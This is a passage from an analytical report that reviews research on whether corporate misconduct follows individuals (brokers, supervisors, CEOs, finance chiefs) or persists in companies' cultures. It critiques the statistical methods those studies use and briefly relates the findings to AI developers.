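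A single scandal could also produce complaints over several years and make one offence look like many. This probably explains part of the high rate just after an offence, when 11 percent of offenders had new misconduct recorded within a year. It is less likely to explain the ninth year, when the rate was still 1.5 percent. Closer scrutiny may also raise the recorded rate, because FINRA expects supervisors to know when an employee needs "heightened supervision", and people who are watched more closely get caught more often.

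The comparison also doesn't establish where the tendency came from. A broker who learned to mislead customers at his first firm might keep doing it for the rest of his career. He would look like a bad apple to every later employer, even though his first firm had made him one. Many of the repeat offenders also never changed firms, so their repeated misconduct isn't evidence that brokers carry the behavior from one firm to another.

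A misconduct record is also a weak predictor of whether any one broker will commit new misconduct. A broker with a record has roughly a 3 percent chance of new misconduct in a typical year, and past records alone explained less than 1 percent of the variation in new misconduct.

Firms punish offenders. In the year after misconduct, 48 percent of brokers left their firm, compared with 19 percent of other brokers. But 44 percent of those who left found a job at another firm within a year, not far below the 52 percent of leavers without recent misconduct. Overall, about half of offenders stayed at their firm, a fifth moved to another and a little over a quarter left the industry. The firms that hired offenders were smaller, paid almost $15,000 a year less on average and employed more people with misconduct records.

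In 2015, almost one in five brokers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with about one in thirty-six at USAA Financial Advisors. Differences between firms also lasted. Each additional percentage point of misconduct at a firm in one year predicted about a third of a point more the next year. The rate among employees was about 40 percent higher at firms where an owner or executive had a record.

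A firm can keep a high misconduct rate without corrupting anyone if it hires the people other firms dismiss, so this is weaker support for the bad-barrel explanation than it first appears. Egan and colleagues found that firms with more misconduct hired more brokers with recent misconduct and were more lenient toward their own. New misconduct raised a broker's chance of leaving by about 33 percentage points at an average firm, but by only 24 at a firm with an unusually high misconduct rate.

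Those hiring and firing decisions are features of the company, so replacing the ten worst brokers will not help for long if the firm recruits the next ten the same way. Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms survive because many customers never check a broker's record. Misconduct was more common at firms that served retail investors, and in counties with more elderly and fewer college-educated residents.

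### Whether dishonest brokers end up at honest firms

Assadi reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who works where. The person and company effects in the thesis were negatively correlated, at −0.65 in the all-brokers sample and −0.42 in the active-brokers sample. Taken literally, brokers inclined to cheat tend to work at firms that discourage cheating, and honest brokers at rogue firms. Assadi called this a "mismatch on ethics" and used the match effects to measure how much misconduct this mismatch explained.

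The two-way model can produce a negative correlation even where none exists. Suppose that 0.25 points of Cara's misconduct rate at firm B came from bad luck, such as a market crash that made her branch's customers more likely to complain. Firm B is then no worse than firm A, and Ben's true person effect is 0.50. But the model estimates the difference between the firms from Cara's move alone, so it overstates firm B's effect by 0.25 points and understates Ben's by the same amount. Good luck for Cara would have caused the opposite errors. An error in a firm's effect creates an opposite error in the effects of the people who work there, and many such errors together look like a mismatch between people and firms.

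Economists call this limited mobility bias, because it is worst where few people move between firms. Researchers studying wages had expected productive workers to gather at high-paying firms, but for years the bias misled them, and they often found a correlation close to zero or negative. *High Wage Workers Match with High Wage Firms*, a study of German social security records, found that the bias was substantial in samples with little movement and that the true correlation was clearly positive. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, by Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, also found severe bias in American and European data.

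Assadi knew of the problem and repeated the analysis on groups with more movement, such as firms with more than ten movers in the sample. The correlation stayed negative, but this is only modestly reassuring, because ten movers will usually have no recorded misconduct in a given year, and one complaint can change the estimate for the whole firm. Wage data also include a useful number for every worker every year, whereas more than 99 percent of the yearly records in Assadi's samples contain no misconduct.

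Egan and colleagues found that brokers with recent misconduct moved to firms with more offenders than the firms that hired their former colleagues. The same pattern held when a firm shut down and all its brokers had to look for work, so it does not depend on which brokers chose to leave. This evidence is more direct because it doesn't rely on estimates of hidden tendencies, and it makes Assadi's mismatch hard to believe. Match effects may still be real, since some brokers may behave badly only at certain firms, but a large match effect doesn't show that honest people are working for rogue firms.

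### Supervisors who change firms

Branch supervisors have more influence than brokers over brokers' pay and who sits next to whom. Kowaleski and colleagues examined whether misconduct at a branch follows the supervisor or stays with the firm. Supervisors must pass their own FINRA exam, so the researchers could identify about 137,000 of them between 2007 and 2017. More than half changed firms. In an average year, 1 percent of the employees at a branch committed recorded misconduct.

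Supervisors' person effects explained 16 percent of all variation in branch misconduct and company effects explained 7 percent, a ratio of 2.3. Excluding offences that involved the supervisors themselves reduced the ratio to 1.4.

The ratio fell further when the model allowed each firm's effect to change from year to year. Firms then explained 17 percent of the variation and supervisors still explained 16 percent, a ratio of about 1.0. The original model had treated each firm as unchanging, but a firm's pay schemes, controls and sales targets can all change within a few years. Part of the increase in the firms' share is automatic, because the new model has many more firm effects and can therefore fit more chance variation. Even so, the result suggests that the original ratio understated how much firms matter.

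Kowaleski and colleagues tested whether their result could come simply from having about ten times as many supervisors as firms. They ran the same model on two outcomes that headquarters can control more easily. Supervisors explained 0.71 times as much as firms for the number of employees at a branch, and 0.56 times as much for the share of employees licensed as investment advisers. The researchers also repeated the original analysis 200 times, each time removing a random half of the supervisors, and supervisors still explained an average of 2.0 times as much as firms.

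These checks show that the model does not automatically favor supervisors as the explanation for every outcome, but they are less useful for ruling out distortion from rare events. Luck hardly affects the headcount estimates, because a branch with twenty employees this year will probably have about twenty next year. At a branch of four people, however, a single complaint raises the misconduct rate from zero to 25 percent. Removing half the supervisors adds no years of data on the rest, so luck distorts each remaining estimate as much as before.

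The study's own F-statistics give little support to the claim that supervisors matter twice as much as firms. An F-statistic compares what a group of effects explains with what the same number of meaningless labels would explain by chance, and a value near 1 means there is little difference. For headcount, the F-statistic for supervisors was 11.57. For misconduct, it was 1.01 for supervisors, which is statistically different from 1 only because the sample is so large, and 0.26 for firms. Once firm effects could vary from year to year, the statistic for supervisors was 1.00, no better than chance, while the one for firms rose to 2.12. These statistics may be distorted because the data repeat each branch's misconduct rate for every supervisor who works there.

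Another part of the study avoids this problem. Kowaleski and colleagues grouped newly arrived supervisors by how much misconduct had occurred at their previous branches. Misconduct rose after a branch hired a supervisor from a high-misconduct branch, but not after it hired one from a low-misconduct branch. Bad luck at the old branch cannot explain an increase at the new one, so the supervisors probably did bring something with them. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, or a tenth of the average rate, which is far smaller than one might expect from the ratio of 2.3.

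The new firm may also have chosen a lax supervisor on purpose. To address this, the researchers looked at supervisors who changed employers because their branch had closed. The ratio was 2.1 for this group and above 2.3 after excluding branches with recent misconduct, but only 1.2 for supervisors who moved to another state. A closure makes it less likely that misconduct caused the move, but the new employer still chooses whom to hire, and chance could still have affected the ratios.

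The effect that supervisors carry from firm to firm need not come from their character. In 2010 the state regulators who design one of the licensing exams cut the share of questions on rules and ethics from 80 to 50 percent. Branches run by supervisors who had passed the older version had less misconduct than those run by other supervisors at the same firm in the same year, though the evidence was statistically weak. A person effect can therefore include training, which a company or a regulator could change.

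Companies also influence how much their supervisors matter. At branches more than 500 miles from headquarters, supervisors explained over nine times as much of the variation as firms did, compared with 1.7 times as much at closer branches. The exact figures are uncertain for the same reasons as before, but the direction makes sense because a supervisor whom headquarters rarely checks has more freedom to run a branch well or badly. *The effect of supervisors on employee misconduct* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2024), the published version of the study, reports that supervisors' influence declined after firms made major improvements to their internal controls.

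### How far the results apply beyond brokers

Brokers who cheat customers mostly do so for their own gain. Customers often complain that a broker recommended an unsuitable investment, and some brokers trade repeatedly in a customer's account just to collect commissions. The firm may take a share of the commission, but it may also have to pay the customer back. The median settlement in Egan and colleagues' data was $40,000. A broker can do this alone, and can do it again at the next firm with new customers.

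Misconduct that mainly benefits the company usually needs more people. An engineer who helped rig an emissions test could not easily repeat the fraud at a carmaker whose managers did not allow it. Assadi acknowledges that individuals may matter more in this industry than in others because brokers work independently and their misconduct is easy to observe. A larger share of misconduct therefore probably follows a broker than would follow an ordinary employee who took part in a company-wide fraud.

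The findings on supervisors are somewhat more relevant to company leaders, because they concern what happens to other people's conduct when the person in charge changes. But a chief executive, unlike a branch supervisor, can redesign the company's pay schemes and controls, so a leader's influence on misconduct could be much larger, though the brokerage records cannot show by how much.

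## Chief executives and finance chiefs followed from company to company

Studies of large American companies seem to confirm that chief executives affect misconduct much more than branch supervisors do. Kutter (2022), in *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, attributes more than half of the explained differences in how often companies break federal rules to chief executives. But few people run two large companies, and those who do usually got the second job because a board picked them. So there is fairly good evidence that misconduct changes when executives change, but much weaker evidence that executives bring it to their next employer.

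### What "style" means

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, started this line of research by studying ordinary business decisions. They combined lists of the chief executives of the 800 largest American companies with lists of the best-paid executives at 1,500 public companies, covering 1969 to 1999. They kept only the companies where at least one top executive had also worked at another company in the data, for at least three years at each. This left about 600 companies and just over 500 executives.

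They used "style" to mean a pattern in a manager's decisions that persists over time and from one job to another. For example, an executive has an acquisitive style if a company buys more competitors than usual while the executive is there, and the executive's next employer also starts buying more than it used to. Under this definition, the pattern may come from the executive's preferences, skills or opinions.

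Bertrand and Schoar measured style with the same kind of model as the broker studies, but applied it to investment, debt, dividends and similar policies. They judged the result by adjusted R-squared, which is the fraction of variation in an outcome that a model explains, with a deduction for the number of effects in the model because every extra effect fits some variation by chance. Adding managers to a model that already included the companies raised adjusted R-squared by an average of more than four percentage points. The managers mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, cost-cutting and how comfortably a company's earnings covered its interest payments.

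Managers who made more acquisitions spent less on equipment and research. Executives with a business degree followed more aggressive strategies, and older generations of chief executives were more conservative. Researchers have since applied the method to other outcomes. For example, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found manager effects on a company's exposure to movements in the whole market.

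None of these outcomes is misconduct, but cost-cutting comes close, because an executive who cuts costs at every employer may also cut spending on safety.

### Chief executives and violations of federal rules

Kutter's thesis applies the idea directly to misconduct. Its first study uses Violation Tracker, a database of penalties compiled by the research group Good Jobs First. Between 2000 and 2018, more than 50 federal agencies imposed $57.3 billion in penalties on 772 public companies in the sample for 28,590 violations. Another 1,533 companies in the sample had no violations. Kutter left out banks, insurers and regulated utilities.

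Most of these violations are far less dramatic than the Volkswagen fraud. Workplace safety offences make up 69 percent of the violations but only 5 percent of the penalties, while financial offences make up 2 percent of the violations and 39 percent of the penalties. More than a quarter of the violations concern railroad safety. A count of violations therefore mostly measures how often inspectors found a company breaking rules in its daily operations.

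Kutter looked at whether each company had any violations in a given year, how many it had, and how much it paid in penalties. The last two are on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few very large cases from dominating the results. Separating the effects of chief executives from those of companies requires executives who moved between companies, so this part of the study covers only 272 companies. These companies employed 149 chief executives who ran at least two companies in the sample and 477 who ran only one.

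The chief executives' effects were statistically significant for all three outcomes. They accounted for 57 percent of the explained variation in whether a company had a violation, 56 percent in the number of violations and 65 percent in the penalties. Luck is a smaller problem here than it was for brokers, because violations are common. Companies in the full sample had at least one in 23 percent of years. Even after adjustment for the number of effects, the model explains 74 percent of all variation in the number of violations.

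The results were weaker for financial offences. After the same deduction, the model explained about half of the variation in whether a company had a safety or an environmental violation in a given year, a quarter for violations of employment law, and only 9 percent for financial offences. When Kutter counted only accounting fraud and other securities offences, the chief executives' effects were no longer significant. Chief executives may have less influence on financial offences, but the sample also contains only 547 such offences in more than 24,000 company-years, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

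If some executives had less respect for rules in general, those with many violations of one kind should also have many of the others. This was partly true. Chief executives with more safety violations than expected also tended to have more environmental and employment violations, with rank correlations of about 0.2. (A rank correlation compares people's positions in two lists, so extreme values matter less.) For safety and financial offences, the rank correlation was −0.28 but the ordinary correlation was 0.25. Because these have opposite signs, these data can't be used to tell whether executives who neglect safety are also more likely to cheat investors.

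Kutter also found that more able chief executives had more violations. "Ability" here means how much revenue a company gets from its resources, after allowing for its size, market share and other advantages. A chief executive who scored one standard deviation higher raised the chance of a violation in a given year from 22.6 to 23.6 percent. The link held for safety, labor and environmental offences but not for financial ones.

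Kutter argues that able managers have more profitable uses for the money that compliance would cost, and are better at avoiding or reducing penalties. Another explanation is that skimping on safety makes a company look efficient, so the measure of ability may partly reflect the misconduct it is meant to predict. A second measure, based on how the company's shares performed against its industry, avoids part of this problem and gave similar but weaker results.

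### Finance chiefs and misstated accounts

The thesis's second study, which Kutter wrote with Katharina Weiß, compares chief executives with chief financial officers, who oversee a company's accounts. Kutter and Weiß followed both groups from 1995 to 2016 and identified the years for which a company later had to correct its accounts because they broke accounting rules. About 12 percent of company-years had such misstatements, some of which were honest mistakes and others fraud.

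Kutter and Weiß attribute 26.93 percent of the explained variation in misreporting to chief executives and 42.94 percent to finance chiefs. Each figure comes from a model that also accounts for who held the other job. The results changed little after allowing for the shares and options the executives held.

They then looked only at irregularities, which are more serious and probably deliberate misstatements. Once they accounted for the finance chief, the chief executive no longer had a significant effect, but the finance chief's effect remained. They conclude that finance chiefs use their own discretion and do not merely give in to pressure from above.

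This makes sense for accounts, because the finance chief chooses the accounting treatments and prepares the reports, and few other people can falsify them. It also fits the first study's weak results for chief executives and financial offences. If it is right, a board that dismisses only the chief executive after an accounting scandal may leave the more important person in place.

The estimated effects are too large to take at face value, however. Replacing a finance chief at the 25th percentile of estimated effects with one at the 75th would raise the probability of misreporting by 23 percentage points, when the average probability is only 13 percent. Kutter and Weiß acknowledge that effects this large make it doubtful that the executives alone are responsible.

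### What the percentages are percentages of

The percentages above are shares of the variation the model explains. Multiplying each by the model's R-squared gives a share of the total variation.

| Outcome | Executive | Share of explained variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation in a year | Chief executive | 57% | 37% |
| Number of violations | Chief executive | 56% | 45% |
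| Amount of penalties | Chief executive | 65% | 41% |
| Misreported accounts | Chief executive | 27% | 19% |
| Misreported accounts | Finance chief | 43% | 27% |

For comparison, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, found that chief executives explain about 30 percent of all variation in companies' social responsibility scores. Corporate social responsibility covers what companies do for employees, communities and the environment beyond what the law requires. Chief executives had more influence on responsible activities than on irresponsible ones, which are closer to misconduct.

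That 30 percent depends partly on the choice of method. In an example from Wernicke and colleagues, three chief executives run a company in turn, and it scores 5, 10 and 12 under them. The usual method compares the second with the company's average of 9 and credits that person with a difference of 1. Wernicke and colleagues compare each chief executive with the one before, so they credit the second with a difference of 5. They argue that this is fairer because nobody should be judged against their own successors, but they acknowledge that it makes chief executives look more important and companies less so.

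Social responsibility scores also depend heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. Kutter cites research suggesting that the scores often don't match what companies do, which is a good reason to prefer penalties as a measure.

A more serious problem is that these models can barely separate the executives from their companies. In the study of misreporting, a model with company effects but no chief executives explained 50.7 percent of all variation. Adding the chief executives raised this by 3.77 points, to 54.5 percent. Yet when Kutter and Weiß divided up the explained variation in the second model, they attributed 54.7 percent of it to chief executives, or about 30 points. The companies alone could have explained about 26 of those points.

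Suppose one man ran two companies, and the sample contains only his years in charge. The first company misreported in 10 percent of those years and the second in 20 percent. The model can give him a person effect of 0 and the companies effects of 10 and 20, or it can give him 10 and the companies 0 and 10. Both versions fit the records perfectly, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. Only companies that employed two movers help to separate the effects, and there were few of them, because the 234 chief executives in this sample had run 430 different companies.

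The same problem weakens the comparison between the two jobs. Adding finance chiefs to the company effects raised R-squared by 12.17 points, about three times as much as adding chief executives did. But more finance chiefs had moved, and more of them had worked at companies that also employed another mover. Judging from the published R-squared figures, the model had about 400 extra numbers to adjust for finance chiefs and only about 30 for chief executives. Much of the chief executives' influence may therefore be counted in the company effects.

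Kutter and Weiß made a more even comparison using all 3,105 companies in their data. Splitting each company's history by chief executive raised adjusted R-squared, a measure of how well the model fits, by 11.7 points, and splitting it by finance chief raised it by 15.8. The increase was still larger for finance chiefs, but the gap was much smaller than in the previous comparison. This is still weak evidence about character because, as with brokers, a single episode that affects several years can look like a lasting trait.

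Kutter's study of federal violations has a related weakness. Its 149 movers link the 272 companies into more than a hundred small groups, many of them two companies that shared a chief executive. As with brokerage firms, the model can compare companies only if a chain of movers connects them. The figure of 55.79 percent therefore depends partly on a statistical convention. Kutter does not report how much the chief executives add to R-squared.

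The study is better at comparing successive chief executives of the same company, and the differences between them are large. But three-quarters of these executives ran only one company in the sample. Their "person effects" describe what happened at that company while they were in charge, including the results of other changes, such as a merger or a fall in demand. The data don't show whether any of these effects followed them to another company.

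### Warning signs in executives' trading and private lives

Some researchers avoid the problem by looking for a sign of dishonesty in something the executive does alone, then checking whether it predicts misconduct at the company. Usman Ali and David Hirshleifer used executives' trades in their own companies' shares. Hirshleifer's summary of the work, *Opportunism as a Managerial Trait* (Ethical Systems), explains how they identified suspicious traders in data from 1986 to 2014.

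Executives usually know their company's quarterly earnings before they are announced. Ali and Hirshleifer measured how much each executive's trades in the weeks before an announcement gained in the five days around it. Each year they ranked executives by these past profits and classed the top fifth as opportunistic. Copying this group's later trades would have earned an abnormal return of 1.12 percent a month, compared with 0.5 percent from copying all executives. Most of the gain came from trades made at other times of the quarter, so the group's habit of profitable trading extended beyond the weeks before announcements.

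They also compared opportunistic executives with others at the same company in the same year and found similar results. A lax company culture cannot easily explain this, since both groups worked in the same culture. The difference might still come from better access to information, because a chief executive learns more than a head of personnel does.

Opportunistic trading was also associated with other misconduct. When the chief executive or finance chief was an opportunistic trader, the company was 15.5 percent more likely to restate its earnings and 18.7 percent more likely to have backdated stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. These companies also faced more lawsuits and enforcement actions, and they paid their top executives more than the companies' circumstances seemed to justify.

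This second set of results is weaker evidence for the bad-apple explanation than the first, because it compares different companies. A company that tolerates insider trading may tolerate false accounts as well, and Hirshleifer concedes that culture could explain part of the link. The cause matters less for prediction, since the trades can serve as a warning to boards and regulators either way, as Ethical Systems points out.

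Behavior outside work gives a cleaner test, since an employer can hardly be responsible for an executive's old driving offences. A preliminary paper, *Executives’ “Off-The-Job” Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2011), compared 110 companies that had committed accounting fraud with 110 similar companies that had not. When the fraud began, 20 percent of the chief executives at the fraudulent companies had a record of legal infractions, from speeding tickets to domestic violence, compared with 5 percent at the other companies.

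Davidson and colleagues then examined 75 of the fraudulent companies and found that the executives' records predicted whether regulators would name the chief executive or the finance chief as a perpetrator, even though both had worked under the same culture and controls. They found little sign that controls weakened under chief executives with a record, so these people seem to have been more willing to cheat without necessarily making the company worse.

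These results suggest that some of the risk of fraud comes from the person and exists before they take the job. A speeding ticket is still not a useful test for hiring. About 80 percent of the chief executives at the fraudulent companies had no record. Half the companies in the sample were fraudulent, but fraud is much rarer in the real world, so nearly all executives with a record will never commit it.

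### Whether boards choose the change they want

Bertrand and Schoar saw two possible explanations for their results from the start. Managers may impose their own style on a company whose owners supervise them poorly. Or a board may decide that the company needs to grow by acquisition and look for a manager known for that. In both cases the company changes after the new manager arrives, but in the second the manager is carrying out the board's decision.

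One way to separate the influence of executives from that of their companies is to study departures that no board planned. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined what happened after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to company policy. Small (2011) posted an earlier version on a Harvard Law School forum as *Managers Who Lack Style*. That version covered 8,615 companies between 1990 and 2007 and included departures due to death, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirement.

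If chief executives have personal styles, a company's policies should change more than usual when an unplanned departure brings in a new leader. Some successors will borrow more than their predecessors and others less, so the average change may be zero even if the individual changes are large. But Fee and colleagues found that investment, growth, debt and profitability varied no more after these departures than they normally do.

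After other departures, including dismissals, policies did change more than usual. The changes were larger when the company could probably choose from many candidates, as one would expect if boards decide on a new direction and then look for somebody to follow it. Fee and colleagues concluded that managers do not carry their styles from one employer to another.

They also found that the standard statistical test for style, the F-test, is unsuitable, probably in part because company policies change slowly. If a company's debt rises for six years and then falls for six, and the chief executive happens to change in the middle, the test will tend to indicate that the two chief executives had different styles. Kutter's solo study and the one with Weiß both relied on F-tests to show that executives matter, so this criticism applies to both.

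One of several good replies is that a death may remove a chief executive at random, but the board still chooses the successor. A board that was satisfied with the old policy will probably look for someone who will continue it, and the company will then hardly change even if chief executives have a great deal of power. Bertrand and Schoar had already argued that when a company's best strategy stays the same, a new manager's style will continue the old one's.

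More recent work on chief executives' deaths suggests that individual leaders do matter to companies. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) found that many of these deaths cause large changes in the share price, some upward and some downward. Share prices usually rise when an old chief executive dies. Investors, at least, think some chief executives are better than others, though they are judging a company's value and not its honesty.

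Kutter also tried to answer the objection by keeping only the years that followed a chief executive's death, illness or voluntary retirement. More able chief executives still had more safety, labor and environmental violations. But Kutter applied this restriction only to the link between ability and violations, not to the main analysis, which attributes more than half of the explained variation to chief executives.

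Kutter and Weiß repeated their analysis of misreporting with 85 chief executives and 69 finance chiefs at companies where the departures were probably not forced. The executives' effects remained significant and made up more of the explained variation than before, 41 percent for chief executives and 47 percent for finance chiefs. But with so few people, the estimates are hard to believe. The gap between finance chiefs at the lower and upper quartiles grew to 54 percentage points, even though the companies misreported in only 12 percent of years. Kutter and Weiß also accept that they cannot rule out that boards chose executives to suit the company's needs.

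Wernicke and colleagues also found a similar estimate for social responsibility scores when they kept only unplanned changes of chief executive. The results are therefore less likely to come entirely from boards that dismissed one leader to reverse course. But the board, rather than the new leader, could still have determined what happened next.

### Executives with a tainted record on other companies' boards

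Some executives join another company after a scandal, though usually as outside directors rather than managers. Ertimur's *Tainted Executives as Outside Directors* describes a study with Jingjing Zhang and Leah Baer of chief executives, finance chiefs and presidents named in shareholder lawsuits that ended in a settlement. The study covers 2002 to 2014.

Executives from the most serious cases were about twice as likely to lose a seat on another company's board as similar executives without a lawsuit (odds ratios of 1.9 to 2.7). Executives from minor cases were more likely to gain a seat. Shareholder lawsuits became less likely at companies that appointed an executive from one of these cases, whereas they should have become more likely if the executives brought misconduct with them. Sales at these companies also grew faster, and the chief executive's pay did not rise.

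Investors had expected worse, since share prices reacted about one percentage point less favorably to these appointments than to those of untainted executives. Ertimur and her colleagues think that little-known companies accept an executive's damaged reputation to get experience they could not otherwise attract.

This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest version of the bad-apple explanation, in which a guilty person corrupts any company that hires him. An outside director attends meetings and gives advice, and has much less influence on daily conduct than a chief executive. The new companies were also less likely to put tainted executives on the committees that oversee governance, which suggests they took precautions. A settlement does not establish that the executive did anything wrong, so the group probably includes some innocent people who were in charge when the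 share price fell.

### What an executive's record can predict

The strongest evidence here comes from comparing executives' trades and legal records within a single company, which reveals real but modest differences. The much larger percentages in Kutter's thesis show that a company's conduct varies a great deal from one leader to the next, but not how much of that variation would follow a leader to another company.

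The criticism by Fee and colleagues is strong for business policies but less certain for misconduct, which they did not study. Boards openly discuss how much to borrow or which companies to buy, but few would look for a chief executive who breaks safety rules. A board may still hire one by accident if it wants lower costs and picks someone known for cutting them. Injuries may then rise because of a choice that the board and the executive made together.

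Someone who only wants to predict what a company will do has little need to know whether the board or the executive is responsible. If an executive whose last two employers had many violations takes over a third company, the risk there has probably risen, either because of the executive's habits or because the board chose to run the company that way. The distinction matters a great deal for the remedy, because dismissing the executive will achieve little if the same board then looks for a similar replacement.

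These findings apply only loosely to AI developers. The studies cover large American public companies, and the executives who moved between them were mostly professional managers hired by a board. A founder who still runs a company got the job by starting it, so there is less reason to worry that a board chose the leader for a certain style. But if the founder has never run another company, nobody can tell the founder's habits from the company's.

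In Kutter's data, the chief executive seems to matter more for safety offences than for financial ones. A developer that skips a promised test to save time is behaving more like an employer that neglects safety than like one that falsifies its accounts. However, the safety violations in Kutter's data broke laws that inspectors enforce with fines. Many of the safety commitments developers make are voluntary and have no inspectors, so a chief executive has more freedom to ignore them, and outsiders have a less complete record of whether they were kept.

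## What remains in a company after its leaders leave

According to the bad-barrel explanation, misconduct continues after the people responsible leave because the company's culture remains. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by following companies through changes of leadership, and have found that a company's culture usually changes little when a new chief executive takes over, even after an accounting fraud. There is weaker evidence that this lasting culture causes misconduct to continue, partly because the largest study of culture measures what executives say, not whether they obey the law.

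### Culture measured by executives' words

*Set in Stone* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the culture of 6,917 American public companies between 2002 and 2021, using transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with analysts. A program started with a few words for each of five values (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork) and learned which other words belong with them. It then measured how much of this vocabulary came up in the question-and-answer part of each call. The company's culture score is the sum of the five results.

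A high score indicates what the researchers call a strong culture, though not necessarily an honest one. A company whose executives talk constantly about innovation and never mention integrity can score well.

Differences between companies lasted. Each year Li and colleagues sorted the companies into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The top group's average fell from 23.0 to 20.1 and the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0, leaving 57 percent of the original gap. Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years, as one would expect if some companies had unusual scores the year they were sorted.

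The researchers then estimated how much of the variation was attributable to companies and how much to chief executives. They did this for 2,587 companies from the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. They also did it separately for 122 companies that had employed "movers", people who had been chief executive of at least two companies for three years or more at each. They repeated the analysis for each value alone and for a second culture score based on Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously.

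| Measure of culture | Companies studied | Company share of explained variation | Chief executive share of explained variation | Variation the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five values | Full sample | 86% | 13% | 75% |
| All five values | With movers | 95% | 1% | 77% |
| Integrity alone | Full sample | 80% | 19% | 53% |
| Integrity alone | With movers | 95% | 2% | 55% |
| Employee reviews | Full sample | 93% | 6% | 62% |

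Integrity, the value closest to misconduct, also persists, but less than the other four values. Its company share is the lowest of the five in the full sample, and the model leaves almost half of its variation unexplained. Some of that unexplained variation may be noise, because if executives rarely discuss integrity with analysts, a few extra words can change a company's score.

A lasting integrity score also shows only that a company keeps talking about integrity, and executives who are deceiving investors have good reason to do that. The employee reviews help because reviewers have less reason to repeat the company's official line. The results were much the same whether the researchers used the positive or the negative part of each review.

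The company effect includes anything about a company that stays the same, such as its products. A software maker will probably always talk more about innovation than a landlord. Li and colleagues partly dealt with this by removing the differences they could predict from a company's industry, size, age and finances. The remaining differences were still large and lasted just as long.

### When the chief executive changes

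Li and colleagues also compared companies that changed their chief executive with those that did not. On average, the culture score rose a little just after the change, mainly because of more talk about innovation and respect, then returned to its old level within a few years. The pattern depended on why the old chief executive left and where the new one came from.

| Type of change | Number of cases | What happened to the culture score |
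|---|---|---|
| Death, illness or retirement | 1,496 | Little change |
| Departure after poor performance | 410 | Shifted for two years, then reversed in the third |
| Successor from outside the company | 319 | Shifted slightly in the first year, then reversed |
| Founder replaced by a non-founder | 193 | No significant change |

The scores also returned to their old levels when at least half of the other top executives left. A new chief executive hired to fix a failing company naturally talks about doing things differently, but that talk seems to fade by the third year. What new leaders say in their first two years is therefore weak evidence that a company has reformed.

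The result for founders is less certain than it looks, because a moderate change could go undetected in a sample of 193. Li and colleagues suggest that founders may choose successors who fit the existing culture.

The study also examined 190 accounting frauds that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. The culture score did not change significantly in the three years after the fraud came to light. Perhaps culture helped to cause these frauds and the companies failed to repair it, or perhaps culture, as measured here, had little to do with them. The study doesn't compare the integrity scores of fraudulent and honest companies before the frauds, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

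Li and colleagues looked for large, lasting changes, in which a company moved at least a quarter of the way up or down the ranking and stayed there for three years or more. Among S&P 1500 companies over twenty years, they found 59 such moves up and 57 down, while the same companies changed chief executives more than 2,000 times. The moves tended to accompany wider changes in a company's organization or business conditions, so a new leader alone was seldom enough to produce one.

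### The founding imprint

To find out whether culture dates from a company's early years, Li and colleagues took 1,236 companies that had first sold shares to the public in 2002 or later. They used the culture score in the year of this initial public offering (IPO) to predict later scores, and allowed its influence to fade with time. In the simplest version,

influence of the IPO score = 0.781 − 0.078 × ln(years since the IPO).

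Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then slowly. A company that scored one point higher than another at its IPO would score about 0.78 points higher after one year and 0.60 points higher after ten. No company in the test had been public for even twenty years, so much longer projections don't mean much. The influence would take about 150 years to fall by half and, according to another version of the paper, more than 22,300 years to vanish.

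After the researchers accounted for industry, finances and other characteristics, a difference of one standard deviation in the IPO score still predicted a difference of 0.45 standard deviations later. None of the other characteristics was as strong a predictor.

This result could arise just because some founders were still in charge, so Li and colleagues removed the years in which a founder was chief executive or sat on the board. The formula for the early culture's influence became 0.821 − 0.113 × ln(years since the IPO), which implies that the influence halves in about 38 years instead of 150. The early culture therefore seems to survive the founders' departure but to fade faster without them.

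This test probably left many founders in the data. The researchers identified founders only at companies that had at some time belonged to the S&P 1500, and many newly public companies never join it. Excluding the known founders removed only a tenth of the observations, which is surprisingly few for such young companies. The imprint may therefore fade faster than the 38-year figure implies.

An IPO is also late to look for a founder's influence, since half of the companies with known founding dates were more than nine years old by then. But the result held for companies that went public within ten years of their founding. It was much weaker in employee reviews, where an extra point in the score at the IPO predicted only 0.22 extra points later, and about half that after accounting for other characteristics. Among 2,761 private companies, however, the first available review score predicted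 later ones about as well as scores from earnings calls did.

Li and colleagues looked for the source of the imprint in the founders' backgrounds. They argue that any such link is probably causal, because companies choose their executives but not their founders. Companies whose founders began their careers in a recession scored about 0.9 points lower (the average was 13.4). Companies whose founders had ancestors from countries where people dislike uncertainty scored higher, including for integrity. Pan, Siegel and Wang (2017) similarly conclude in *Corporate Risk Culture* that founders' attitudes to risk contribute to lasting differences in policies such as research spending.

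These links are weak. In the study by Li and colleagues, founders' backgrounds and company characteristics together explained only about 14 percent of the variation in early culture. The study also reports that founders from racially diverse places build stronger cultures, but the researchers may have accidentally reversed their diversity scale. The measure cannot exceed 0.8 when there are five racial groups, yet the reported average is 0.86. If the scale was reversed, the founders with stronger cultures came from less diverse places.

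This evidence suggests that the early habits of AI developers still run by their founders may survive the founders' departure. It can't show whether these companies behave as they do now because of their early culture or because their founders are still there.

### How a culture outlasts its members

One way a company can keep its culture as people leave is to choose replacements who fit it. Li and colleagues tested this on 2,942 changes of chief executive. They scored each executive on uncertainty avoidance, which is how uncomfortable people in a society feel with unfamiliar situations, based on the country the executive's surname most often came from. Companies with stronger cultures tended to appoint people with higher scores.

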